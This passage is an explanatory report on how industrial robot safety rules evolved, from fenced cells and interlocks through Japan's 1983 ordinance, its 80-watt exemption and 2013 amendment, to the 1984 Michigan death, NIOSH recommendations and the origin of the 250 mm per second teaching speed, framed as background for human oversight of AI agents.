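# How industrial robot safety standards moved from fences to collaborative robots, and what that implies for human oversight of AI

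## Why robots were fenced and who writes the rules

An industrial robot is a programmable arm, or a similar manipulator, that factories use to weld, paint, assemble, pack and load other machines. More than two million were in workplaces worldwide at the end of 2018, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote for its inspectors. For decades nearly all of these robots worked behind fences. From 2006 the international standard ISO 10218, and from 2016 a companion specification, ISO/TS 15066, set conditions under which a person may stand next to a running robot or even touch it. Companies that deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, now face a similar choice about how many human approvals and checks they can drop. Whether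 robots are a good precedent depends on what the fences did and what had to be in place before anyone removed them.

### What made the arm dangerous

The obvious reasons for fencing robots are their weight and speed. By 2006 industrial robots were moving loads of up to 600 kg, and Kock, Bredahl and colleagues, engineers at the robot maker ABB, compared the fence around them to the one between visitors and tigers in a zoo (*Taming the robot*, 2006). They also reported a complaint from industry that robots face stricter rules than overhead cranes, which carry much heavier loads and are controlled by people who make mistakes. The complaint has some merit, but a robot arm, unlike a crane, starts moving without a person operating it.

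OSHA warns that even a robot with a payload of 3 kg can do very dangerous work, because much of the hazard lies in the tool. Kock and colleagues give the example of a cutting head that fires an ultra-high-pressure water jet. If the jet comes on while the arm is pointing the head sideways instead of downwards, it endangers people well beyond the arm's reach.

A less obvious danger is that a robot in the middle of its program can look switched off when it may be waiting for a part or a signal from a conveyor. A product manual from ABB (2013) warns that fast movement can follow even a long stop, and that an outside signal can change a familiar pattern of movement. Programs also contain rare moves, and one program can call another that runs at a different speed. In *Perception of safe robot idle time in virtual reality and real industrial environments*, a study with 32 participants, the robot's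 size and speed affected how long an idle robot seemed safe, though neither indicates when it will next move. Experience can make this worse. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an earlier version of the manual chapter, ranks over-familiarity as the greatest problem among human errors, because people who have watched the same cycle many times put themselves in the arm's way while they program or repair it.

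Early robots could not detect people in their workspace. The controller measured the position and speed of the arm's own joints and compared them with stored values. A person in the arm's path registered, at most, as a joint lagging behind its programmed position, and the controller responded by driving the joint harder until a fault limit tripped.

### The fenced cell

A robot cell is a robot application together with the safeguards that protect people from it. OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987) describe the classic form. A fence surrounds everything the arm can reach and is built so that nobody can get through, over, under or around it. Each gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot and the machinery around it when the gate opens. To restart them, someone must close the gate and operate a control outside the fence. Emergency stop buttons override all other controls,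 and the robot must not restart by itself when power returns after a failure. The guidelines call for brakes to halt a dangerous movement, since cutting the power alone could let the arm drop or fling the workpiece.

The interlock has to work even when part of it fails. Kock and colleagues explain that European and North American rules treated a controller malfunction as a risk to plan for, however unlikely, so the gate switch and its circuit were duplicated. If one channel fails, the other still stops the machine.

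In most cells, the fence is there to keep people out rather than to hold the robot in. Axelent's *Robot safety*, a guide from a company that makes such fences, explains that a large robot can bend a fence permanently and hurt people on the far side. Hard stops on the axes or safety-rated limits in the control system instead confine the arm to a "restricted space", and the fence stands outside that space. If the fence is wire mesh that lets fingers through, Axelent puts the gap between the two at 120 mm or more.

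Some people still have to go inside the fence. Workers making repairs must follow a procedure called lockout, in which they shut off the power, lock the switch in the off position, and release energy stored in springs or compressed air before they touch the machine. US law requires this for servicing machines in general, including robots.

Lockout doesn't work for jobs that need the robot powered on, such as teaching the arm its path. The programmer usually does this with a teach pendant, a portable control box, and often stands within the arm's reach with the normal safeguards off. In this manual mode the robot may move at no more than 250 mm per second, which OSHA considers slow enough for a person to get out of the way. The programmer also holds an enabling device, a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while it is held in the middle position. The robot stops if the programmer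 lets go or squeezes hard, since a frightened person may do either. Some robots have a second manual mode that replays the program at full speed, for instance 2 metres per second. *Towards safety4.0* (Bdiwi, Al Naser and colleagues, 2022) describes the worker as staying outside the cell in this mode.

Fences give the least protection to workers who have to go inside to clear jams, correct bad grips and adjust sensors. OSHA's 1987 guidelines noted that robots had created a new kind of job, the corrective maintenance worker, who is present during all operations to keep the system running and occasionally has to get close to the robot arm. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing, adjustment and repair. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed Japanese accidents and found that the most common cause was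 people entering the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. Kock and colleagues attribute most accidents with machine installations to safety equipment that had been disabled by workers taking a calculated risk to save time. A fence works very well for people who have no reason to enter, but the safety of those who do depends on the lock, the switch and the speed limit, and on nobody bypassing them.

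### Design first, warnings last

The international standard ISO 12100 sets a fixed order of preference for protective measures on machines of every kind. IDEC's *ISO12100*, an explanation by a maker of safety equipment, describes the three steps. The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard, for example by lowering the driving energy or by automating feeding so that nobody needs to reach in. Next, the designer adds safeguards against any remaining hazard, such as guards, interlocks or protective devices. Information, training and protective equipment such as safety glasses come last. A designer may not skip to the last step and rely on warnings alone.

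The steps come in this order because a smaller motor protects everybody all the time, a fence protects anyone who doesn't bypass it, and a warning protects only the people who remember it at the right moment. OSHA also divides the work by step, assigning the first two mainly to the robot's manufacturer and the integrator, and the last mainly to the employer. The integrator is the company that combines robot, tool and safeguards into a working cell. OSHA allows exceptions to the order, since protective gear may be the best measure available against a hot surface.

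The integrator decides which hazards need treatment by carrying out a risk assessment, which documents the hazards in each task, how severe and how likely the harm would be, and what the integrator has done about each hazard. Likelihood depends on how often and how long people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether they could avoid it. OSHA notes that two identical robots in one plant need separate assessments, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway. The integrator also assesses new safeguards, since a guard can create its own hazard, such as a gap in which the arm could trap someone against the guard. ISO 12100 prescribes the method but sets no number for tolerable risk. The people applying it choose the threshold, so two competent teams could disagree about whether the same cell is safe enough.

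Many safeguards are safety functions, meaning control functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Examples are the stop when a gate opens and the speed limit in manual mode. The standard ISO 13849 grades the reliability of safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level covers a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. For level d, the range is one in ten million to one in a million, or on average one dangerous failure in about 110 to 1,100 years of continuous running.

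Three factors determine the required level: whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the person could get out of the way. If a cell contains a fast, heavy robot and people seldom enter it, the injury would be serious, exposure is rare, and a person could scarcely get out of the way, so the gate requires level d. Axelent gives d as the requirement for all but the lightest and slowest robots under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

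### Four ways to share the space

Safety functions of this kind make it possible for a person to enter the working space of a robot in automatic operation, which the standards call a collaborative application. The term describes how a robot is used. "Cobot", the everyday word for an arm sold for such uses, can mislead because an arm that is harmless by itself can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

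ISO/TS 15066 names four techniques. In a monitored stop, the robot stands still with its motors powered while a person is in the shared space, and the control system checks that it stays still. In hand guiding, a person steers the arm directly with a control device, and the arm moves only while they do so. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track a person's distance, and the robot slows or stops before contact is possible. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but the control system or the arm's design limits the force and pressure of contact.

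The four methods overlap. OSHA says the monitored stop always works together with one of the others, and Axelent's account of the 2025 edition lists only three. Many cells combine distance sensing with force limiting, so the robot runs fast when nobody is near and, when somebody comes close, slows to a speed at which a touch is acceptable.

### Who decides

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country, and has no power to make law. Its technical committee 299 writes the robot standards. Experts from robot makers, user companies, research institutes, insurers and public agencies draft them, and the national bodies vote on the drafts. A draft becomes a standard if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A technical specification, such as ISO/TS 15066,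 is a provisional document for matters on which the committee does not yet want to commit to a full standard.

Countries then adopt the text under their own labels. The American version of ISO 10218 is R15.06, which the robot industry's trade association develops and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves. Canada's is Z434. None of these standards is law by itself.

In the United States, robot safety standards acquire legal weight indirectly. OSHA's *Robotics* page states that the agency has no specific standard for robots and that R15.06 and ISO 10218 are not OSHA regulations. General rules on machine guarding and lockout still apply. The General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards, and Mehta (2025), in *Updated standard for industrial robots covers safety, offers clarification*, reports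 that the voluntary R15.06 falls under this clause. A published standard is good evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard and knows a remedy. According to Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety*, the agency can issue a citation only if it has an applicable standard or the General Duty Clause, a violation, a hazard and an employee exposed to it. Such citations are rare and tend to come late. In a presentation on its enforcement, OSHA counted two General Duty Clause citations from 2020 to 2022 that referred to robot industry standards, both after deaths. Private contracts probably matter more day to day. OSHA advises employers to require compliance with R15.06 in their agreements with integrators and to verify it when they accept the finished robot cell.

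Under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new regulation is due to replace in January 2027, whoever places a machine on the market must first assess its risks, declare that it meets the legal safety requirements and attach the CE mark. The integrator normally does this for a robot cell, and for most cells no outside body has to approve the declaration. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to it satisfies the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may depart from the standard but must then show that the result is as safe. Bdiwi and colleagues, engineers at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, object that any change of product, layout or workflow requires a new hazard analysis and can restart the whole procedure. They consider this almost unworkable in factories that change constantly.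 But repeating the analysis also keeps a cell from gradually departing from the conditions under which somebody judged it safe.

In Germany, statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella organisation is the DGUV, can also issue prevention rules that bind their member companies, and they send their own inspectors. Employers must belong to one of these insurers, which pay for treatment and pensions after an injury at work. The insurers also test machines and fund research, so the organisations that pay for injuries have helped decide how hard a robot may press.

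In Japan, the labour ministry regulates robots through an ordinance with the force of law, while separate national standards cover much of the same ground. Hoshi and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ in the technical protective measures they require.

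## Japan's fence rule: the 1981 death, the 80-watt exemption and the 2013 change

Japan wrote its rules for industrial robots after an accident in July 1981 killed a worker at a factory that made transport machinery. He was inspecting and servicing faulty equipment around a robot when its arm pressed into his back, and he died of ruptured internal organs. *On the Special Regulation of Industrial Robots*, a Japanese paper by Fujimori, a former head of a training centre for safety instructors, calls this the Urada case and traces the country's robot rules back to it.

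Accounts of the circumstances differ. *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*, an article on the popular science site IFLScience, identifies the victim as Kenji Urada, 37, who worked at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi. It reports that he jumped over a chain fence and accidentally switched the robot on. If so, the plant already had a barrier, which failed because a worker who had work to do inside went over it.

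Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues at the labour ministry's research institute for industrial safety describe a very similar accident in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (1982), without naming the victim. In their account, a worker noticed trouble in a machine tool that ran in step with a robot. He switched off the link between the two, adjusted the machine by hand and switched the link back on. The arm, which had been waiting behind him, extended fully and pressed him against the machine. This could have happened without any malfunction at that moment, since restoring the link may have given the robot the signal it was waiting for.

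In two other accidents in their report, the robot was also stationary when the victim came near and then started without his expecting it. In one, an operator pressed the start button without noticing that a colleague had stepped within the robot's reach to explain it to two others. In the other, a worker climbed onto a conveyor to remove a defective part, and a limit switch apparently set the loading arm moving. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that even a slow arm can do serious harm if it comes from behind, because the person doesn't see it in time to get away.

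The robots of the time were also unreliable. At one car factory, an arm shot upwards after workers had cut its hydraulic supply, and robots there reportedly moved unexpectedly a dozen or more times a year. In a 1981 magazine survey cited by Kawaguchi and colleagues, the average time between failures was under 1,000 hours in 75% of cases and under 100 hours in 29%. Japan had more than 90,000 robots and no rules for using them safely, so each company relied on its own judgement.

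In July 1982 the labour ministry surveyed 190 cases nationwide. According to Fujimori, it found six robot accidents in 1981, including the Urada case, and contact with the arm had caused five of them. Six accidents are too few to compare the danger of robots with that of other machines, but they showed the ministry what kind of accident it had to prevent.

### The 1983 ordinance

Until then, robots came under the general articles on machinery in the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health, which fills in the details of a 1972 act. Fujimori explains that these articles could not deal with arms that moved unpredictably or could be set off by electrical noise. The ministry therefore added a section on robots, issued on 20 June 1983 and mostly in effect from 1 July. *Labor Law*, a review of Japanese legislation from that year by Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, summarises the section article by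 article. The section places all the duties on the employer.

| Provision | Situation | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 150-3 | Teaching the arm its movements, or checking them, within its reach | Set working rules on procedure, speed, signals between workers, faults and restarting; make sure that the workers or a supervisor can stop the robot; keep everyone else from operating it |
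| Article 150-4 | The robot is running | Where contact could endanger workers, put up a fence or enclosure or take other measures to prevent the danger |
| Article 150-5 | Inspection, repair and adjustment within the arm's reach | Stop the robot and keep others from starting it, for example with a locked switch or a notice; if it has to run, take much the same precautions as for teaching |
| Article 151 | Before teaching begins | Check the wire coverings, the arm's movement, the brake and the emergency stop, and repair any fault |
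| Article 36, items 31 and 32 | Teaching and inspection work | Give workers special training |

Article 150-4 became known as the fence rule, but it doesn't cover the equipment servicing Urada was doing. That work falls under Article 150-5, which calls for stopping the robot and making sure nobody restarts it. Fujimori says that article responds to accidents in which a worker enters to deal with a fault and the robot suddenly resumes normal operation, and names Urada's death as an example.

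The special training the ordinance requires is short. For inspection work, the minimum is nine hours in the classroom and four hours of practice, according to slides from the Japan Robot System Integrator Association. Japanese law requires employers to appoint a qualified supervisor for some other dangerous work. Fujimori explains that the ministry decided against this for robots because they varied too much and workers mostly just patrolled around them. It preferred written rules suited to each robot.

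The ordinance also placed no duties on robot makers. Unlike boilers and cranes, robots need no manufacturing permit or official inspection. In September 1983 the ministry issued a technical guideline on choosing, installing and using robots, but the binding duties stayed with the employer, who had the least influence over the design.

Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito thought the measures had come "belatedly". They wanted employers to be required to interrupt normal operation for teaching and checks, except for trial runs, and they objected to the ordinance's exemption for robots still under research.

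### What could replace a fence in 1983

Article 150-4 asks for "a fence or enclosure" or similar measures, and the ministry explained what else would do in a notice of 28 June 1983. A notice of this kind tells the ministry's regional offices how to apply the ordinance. Fujimori lists four alternatives:

- Safety devices that use light beams or ultrasonic sensors, or pressure-sensitive mats
- Ropes or chains, together with signs that forbid entry during operation and steps to make sure all workers know the rule
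- A watchman who keeps people out
- Monitoring, for example by television camera, combined with a stop when someone comes near

These measures differ greatly in strength. A light beam can stop the robot even if nobody is paying attention, whereas a rope with a sign works only if people obey it. ISO 12100 puts signs in the last step of its order of preference, yet the ministry accepted a rope with a sign in place of a physical barrier. Robots without fences were therefore legal in Japan from the beginning, but none of the four alternatives allowed a worker to stand within reach of a moving arm during production.

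### The 80-watt line

That restriction applied only to machines that counted as industrial robots. Breaches of safety law can carry criminal penalties, so, as Fujimori explains, the ministry had to define exactly which machines the rules covered. It left out those that it thought unlikely to endanger anyone. JARA (2018), the Japan Robot Association, sets out the three exemptions from the ministry's notification of June 1983:

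- Machines whose motors are rated at 80 watts or less
- Machines with a fixed sequence that monotonously repeat a single movement, such as turning or sliding
- Other machines that the head of the ministry's labour standards bureau considers harmless on contact because of their structure or performance

The reasoning was that a weak machine is unlikely to injure anyone on contact and that people can easily predict a single repeated movement. Such machines fell outside the definition of an industrial robot, so employers did not have to install a fence, provide the special training or set the working rules.

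A motor rating is easy to check, but it is a crude measure of danger. Only the largest motor counts, so an arm with six 80 W motors is exempt even though they add up to 480 W. Power is force multiplied by speed, so the same motor can push harder if gears slow the arm down. Ignoring losses, an 80 W motor can push with 320 newtons at 250 mm per second and 800 newtons at 100 mm per second. The rating also doesn't account for the tool attached to the arm.

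According to slides on the labour ministry's website, an earlier edition of ISO 10218 also used 80 W as a guide value, along with a force of 150 newtons. Some thirty years after the ministry set its 80 W threshold, researchers at Japan's national institute for occupational safety measured the force that motors of around 80 W exert on an operator and considered how risky it was (Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2014, *The consideration on the safe work condition of industrial robots*).

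### Where the rule and the ISO standard parted

Japanese factories ran arms with small motors without fences for many years. *Practical Manual for Using Functional Safety*, which the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association (2017) wrote for the ministry, explains that this became harder after the ministry issued guidelines on risk assessment in 2006 and 2007. Even an arm with only 80 W motors could then need a fence if the assessment showed a danger, and larger arms needed a fence or an equivalent anyway. Companies in Europe and the United States had been using collaborative applications since about 2000, and ISO 10218 drew on that experience in 2006.

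ISO 10218 counts a machine as an industrial robot if it has at least three programmable axes, whatever the size of its motors, and it places requirements on the manufacturer and the integrator. Japan's ordinance used motor size to decide which robots it covered, and it regulated the employer. As a result, an employer in Japan had no clear permission to let people work beside a 200 W arm with reliable force limiting, but the ordinance's robot articles did not require a fence around an 80 W arm with a sharp tool.

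Industry took the rule to be stricter than its wording. Kawasaki (2013), the robot maker at whose plant Urada is said to have died, told customers in a newsletter that robots above 80 W had to be enclosed by a fence and that it was uncertain whether people could work beside them. The 1983 notice allowed other measures, but the ministry had never explained when a robot above 80 W posed no danger on contact.

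For their 2012 study, Hoshi and colleagues also surveyed robot makers and users about the differences between the ordinance and Japan's industrial standards. They recommended requiring manufacturers or integrators to tell users about a robot's remaining risks, changing the rules as the technology develops, and making the ordinance consistent with the national standards. Only the last two recommendations point towards looser rules. The first would close a gap that had existed since 1983, when the ministry made employers responsible for machines that other companies had designed.

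The research was part of a project that the ministry had commissioned. *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* (Saito, Hoshi and colleagues, 2015) reports that the institute had been studying since 2011 whether a change was necessary and what effect it would have. The institute's survey found potential demand for collaborative applications, but also problems with how companies assessed risks and how they reduced them by following rules. Saito and colleagues proposed a method based on the EU's regulatory framework and were developing a model robot system to help companies apply the reform properly.

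There was also political pressure. Kawasaki reported that the Cabinet Office's regulatory reform office had proposed to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe that people be allowed to work alongside robots above 80 W on the basis of risk assessments or ISO standards, without changing the ordinance. The company hoped for quick approval to make production sites more efficient.

### The notice of December 2013

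The ministry adopted that approach on 24 December 2013, when it amended its 1983 notice. Its leaflet, *Safety Criteria Clarified for Collaborative Work between People and Industrial Robots* (2013), acknowledges that it had been unclear whether such work was allowed and describes two ways to do it.

An employer can carry out a risk assessment, take the measures it calls for, and conclude that contact with the robot no longer poses a danger to workers. Article 150-4 then doesn't require a fence, because it applies only where contact could endanger someone. The employer must record the result and keep it. The ministry listed three points to consider when estimating how severe and how likely an injury would be:

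- The force and kinetic energy of the arm
- The chance that the arm traps a person against surrounding structures
- The arm's shape and the work situation, for instance a protruding part that could hit an eye, sharp edges, or joints that could trap someone between them

The ministry's companion memo to the prefectural labour bureaus, *Points to Note on the Partial Amendment of the Notice on Article 150-4* (2013), gives examples of what would be enough. The employer may consider the danger of trapping absent if the gap between the arm and nearby structures never falls below 500 mm, or if a trapped person can be freed by hand without the robot's power. For force, the memo refers to the limits in ISO/TS 15066, which ISO was still discussing and did not publish until February 2016. An arm would meet this test if its construction kept it below those limits "without relying on control". This example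 covers arms too weak to exceed the limits, but not arms that depend on sensors and software to stay below them. The examples are not exhaustive, so an employer could still justify a software-limited arm, but not by citing this example.

The other way is to use a robot that was designed, built and installed according to both parts of the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, and to use it as intended. The designer, manufacturer and installer must also have drawn up a technical file and a signed declaration of conformity. The file contains drawings, calculations, test results, the risk assessment, any remaining risks and the operating instructions, much like the file behind a CE mark. It partly meets the first recommendation of Hoshi and colleagues, but only for employers who choose this route. The ministry treats whoever is responsible for the installation's safety as the installer, and this may be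 the employer.

The ministry left the wording of Article 150-4 unchanged but changed how its inspectors were to interpret two parts of it. A robot with a motor above 80 W no longer counted as a "danger" if a recorded assessment showed otherwise, and the ministry added conformity with ISO 10218 to the list of measures equivalent to a fence, which already included light beams, ropes and watchmen. The practical change was large, since a person could now share the space with a running arm above 80 W and even touch it. The 80 W exemption remained.

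The risk assessment route relies most on the employer, because no outside body has to approve the result. Saito and colleagues had found that companies had trouble assessing risk.

The leaflet presents the two routes as alternatives, but the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association's manual tells integrators that they need both conformity with ISO 10218 and a risk assessment, so it is unclear how freely employers may choose. The difference matters for employers who rely on a risk assessment alone, but it is small for those who follow ISO 10218, because the standard itself requires a risk assessment. The manual also says that Japan is the only country where ISO/TS 15066 is compulsory, whereas the memo gives meeting that document's limits as one example of how to show that there is no danger.

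The association warns buyers that the second part of ISO 10218 covers the whole system, including the gripper, the workpiece and the machines around the arm. Many people in Japan took the notice as deregulation that made collaborative robots easy to introduce, and because the ministry wrote of "industrial robots", a reader might think that buying the right arm was enough.

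## The 1984 Michigan death and the American voluntary standard

In January 1979, a machine that fetched parts from storage struck and killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford in Michigan. He died two years before Urada, whom popular accounts sometimes call the first person killed by a robot. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the machine went on working and nobody found him for 30 minutes. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says he was fetching a part from a storage bin, but Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that he had gone in to investigate a malfunction.

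The death led to a lawsuit but not to a new rule. Williams's widow sued Litton Systems, which had designed and built the machine, and a jury awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its employees well and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim without deciding whether Ford had kept those promises. The state's workers' compensation law shields employers from damages claims over workplace injuries, and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. Litton therefore had to pay the settlement itself, though much of the dispute was about Ford's conduct.

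### The die-cast cell

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency that recommends safety measures, investigated the second death, sending a team to the Michigan plant about a month later. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, published by NIOSH's parent agency, the CDC, calls the Michigan death the first documented robot death in the country. Williams's death may not have counted because it involved a storage machine, which is not clearly a robot. OSHA's older manual chapter excludes automatic storage and retrieval systems from the robots it covers.

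The company, a car industry supplier with about 280 employees, had bought a used hydraulic robot and fitted it into an existing production line. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a 27-step cycle that took about a minute. The robot lifted a casting out of the die-cast machine, dipped it into a cooling tank and placed it in a press that trimmed off the excess metal. A safety rail with an interlocked gate ran along two sides of the robot's working range. But a person could walk in without opening the gate, through an 81 cm gap between the gate and the die-cast machine or a 48 cm gap between the far end of the rail and the press.

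At about 1 pm on Saturday, 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old operator entered the robot's work area while it was running. He had an air hose, and colleagues thought he was cleaning scrap metal off the floor. Another employee usually did that job, with the robot on hold. The rear end of the robot trapped him against a steel pole 10 cm thick. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because its program was still driving it to complete the movement.

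The worker at the next machine couldn't see the cell, and he heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Colleagues couldn't move the robot with its teach pendant, so the director of manufacturing used a pendant from another robot to free the operator. The operator's heart had stopped, and he died five days later of brain damage.

The medical examiner found no signs of crushing, and X-rays of the bones and internal organs were clear, so the duration of the pressure probably mattered more than its force. This was a clamping contact, in which a robot traps part of the body and keeps pressing. *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) suggested software that would reverse the robot when it met an obstruction. One American manufacturer had already developed such a system.

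### Why training and the pole both failed

The operator had 15 years of die-casting experience and had finished the robot maker's one-week course three weeks earlier. The course had taught him not to enter while the robot was running. Colleagues considered him one of the most adept operators, but they had seen him inside before and warned him. NIOSH concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim", and CDC suggested that he was overconfident.

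The training covered the arm, but he was killed while standing behind the robot, outside the arm's working zone, in a place that he apparently took to be safe. According to Sanderson and colleagues, neither he nor the management had recognised the danger between the robot's rear end and the pole. Trainers can forbid entry in general, but they can't explain a hazard that nobody has noticed. His earlier visits had presumably ended without harm, which would have made the ban seem overcautious.

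Sanderson and colleagues also wondered whether automation bores workers, who then look for something to do, and whether workers come to see the machine as a teammate. The operator had nicknamed his robot "Robby", but one death is weak evidence for either idea. The evidence for a pattern across countries was somewhat better, since the victims in four reported Japanese deaths were also experienced workers who had gone in to fix something and been pushed from behind against other equipment.

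The company had installed the pole to stop the arm in the rare event that the control system failed and the arm moved erratically. But this robot turned on its base, so its rear end swung as well and could press a person against the pole even in normal operation.

OSHA's current manual chapter lists two possible causes of the accident, both in the design of the cell: a worker could enter without stopping the robot, and the pole was badly placed. This explanation is more useful than the one about behaviour, because the company had already tried training and warnings. The operator's colleagues knew about his habit, so the company could have planned for it.

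After the death, the company replaced the rail with a chain-link fence that closed the gaps. NIOSH's first report said that the fence made unauthorised entry "impossible". Two years later, Sanderson and colleagues wrote only that it made entry "more difficult", and noted that employees sometimes climb fences.

### What NIOSH recommended

In December 1984 NIOSH published an alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*. Of its twelve recommendations, four are to separate workers from robots, and two others partly involve separation.

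| Area | Recommendation | Separates people from the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Barriers with gates that stop the robot when they open | Yes |
| Design | Motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors as a backup, to stop the robot when a worker crosses the barrier | Yes |
| Design | Barriers between the robot and free-standing objects such as posts | Yes |
| Design | Enough clearance around all moving parts | No, but it leaves room to escape |
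| Design | Remote diagnostic instruments, and a second worker ready to switch off the robot if someone has to go in | Partly |
| Design | Good lighting | No |
| Design | Floor markings that show where the robot moves | No, they only warn |
| Training | Knowledge of the robot's full range of motion, its hazards and its emergency stops | No |
| Training | Operators never within reach of a running robot | Yes |
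| Training | Reduced speed during programming, and awareness of places where the robot could trap someone | No |
| Supervision | Nobody enters unless the robot is on hold, powered down or at reduced speed | Partly |
| Supervision | Close supervision of experienced workers, who may become complacent | No |

The victim had already broken the rule that operators stay out of reach, which was one of the separating measures. The others rely on equipment, or on stopping or slowing the robot before anyone goes in. NIOSH also wanted sensors in addition to a fence, whereas Japan's 1983 notice had accepted them in place of one. NIOSH was sponsoring research on a system that combined a light curtain, a pressure mat and an ultrasonic sensor.

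NIOSH accepted reduced robot speed as a substitute for separation when people have to work inside the fence, but it didn't specify a safe speed. It could only ask managers, robot designers, trade journals and safety inspectors to act on its recommendations.

### A standard instead of a rule

The robot industry's trade association was already drafting a standard when the operator died. Sanderson and colleagues cite the 1984 draft for the principle that safeguards should match the type and level of hazard. They explain that ropes, chains and railings only warn people, while a greater hazard may call for a six-foot chain-link fence with an interlocked gate. Some European countries, they reported, were using less guarding to avoid a false sense of security and to encourage the kind of self-discipline that had failed in the Michigan case.

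The association published the standard in 1986 as ANSI/RIA R15.06. OSHA told its inspectors in 1987 that they "may use" it to evaluate robot safety. In guidelines issued at the same time, OSHA accepted a low railing only where a hazard analysis showed minimal danger and a proper guard wasn't feasible, conditions the rail at the Michigan plant would not have met.

Later editions relied even less on fixed rules. The 1999 edition made risk assessment central, although OSHA's older manual chapter, which follows the 1992 edition, already advised a risk assessment at each stage of a robot's development. The 2012 edition adopted both parts of ISO 10218:2011, which cover the robot and the complete system respectively. OSHA describes the 2012 edition as forward-looking because it mainly concerns new installations. A separate technical report explains how to apply it to older installations.

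OSHA has never turned any of these editions into a regulation. It can cite employers under general rules, mainly those on lockout and machine guarding. A federal speaker quoted by Control Design said the general guarding rule covers 90% of machine guarding and leaves "a lot of interpretation" about what is adequate.

Where no specific rule applies, OSHA can use the General Duty Clause (U.S. Code, *Duties of employers and employees*, 2021), which covers only recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure employees. According to the National Law Review, an employer owes this duty only to its own staff. A robot maker therefore does not owe it to its customers' workers, but those workers or their families can sue the maker, as happened to Litton.

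OSHA's guidance works similarly to the standard. *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a note by the law firm Orr & Reno, explains that the manual chapter is not a rule but that OSHA may use it as the basis for a citation.

### Where 250 mm per second came from

A fence can't protect a person who teaches a robot its path from inside the cell, so the 1986 standard required every robot to have a slow speed of no more than 250 mm per second. The robot's design had to keep each axis within that limit after any single foreseeable malfunction. The same limit still applies to teaching today.

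The standard's slow-speed limit did not come from an experiment. Shortly before the standard appeared, Sanderson and colleagues wrote that nobody had determined experimentally what a safe slow speed was. In *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, a 1987 report to NIOSH, Helander and Karwan called the limit "clearly arbitrary" and said that members of the American committee recognised this. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, used about 150 mm per second in its draft standard, based on industry experience and foreign recommendations. Japan's industrial safety association recommended 140 mm per second.

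Only the Japanese figure seems to have been based on an experiment. Eleven people pressed a pendant button that should have raised the arm, but the arm moved towards them, and they had to release the button to stop it. They took 0.53 seconds on average. The researchers added two standard deviations to allow for slow reactions, which gave 1.42 seconds. At 140 mm per second the arm travels just under 20 cm in that time, and they assumed that a programmer's face would be 20 to 30 cm away. By the same calculation, an arm moving at 250 mm per second would travel about 35 cm and hit the programmer.

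NIOSH then supported and took part in laboratory work on the question. In Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, nine men watched an arm move back and forth and pressed an emergency button whenever it went past its target. The arm overshot three times in each series of 20 to 30 movements.

| Arm speed | Average reaction time | Distance travelled past the target |
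|---|---|---|
| 150 mm per second | about 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 250 mm per second | about 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm |
| 450 mm per second | about 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

People reacted faster to the faster arm, probably because its movement was easier to see, so raising the speed from 150 to 250 mm per second added only about 1.5 cm. That seems to favour the higher limit, but the men had nothing else to do and knew that the arm would overrun. Helander and colleagues found the results hard to interpret.

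Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion*, tested conditions closer to real work. His nine subjects, four of them industrial workers, let the arm travel further when their task was more demanding, the light was poor, or the movement began at the edge of their vision. He recommended a maximum speed of 170 mm per second for robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the robot when the operator lets go.

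People may also stand closer to a slower robot. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi, who asked students to stand as near to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 460 mm per second, but 1.3 cm at 140 mm per second. At the lower speed, the arm covers 1.3 cm in less than a tenth of a second, too quickly for anyone to react. Helander and Karwan cautioned that students in a laboratory might judge danger differently from workers.

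The best argument for the 250 mm per second limit is that programmers now also hold an enabling device, so they don't lose time finding and reaching a stop button. Beauchamp's lower limit applied only to robots without an enabling device. The 250 mm per second limit is a convention that works in combination with the device, and the research gives little reason to trust it alone.

### What each approach asked of an employer

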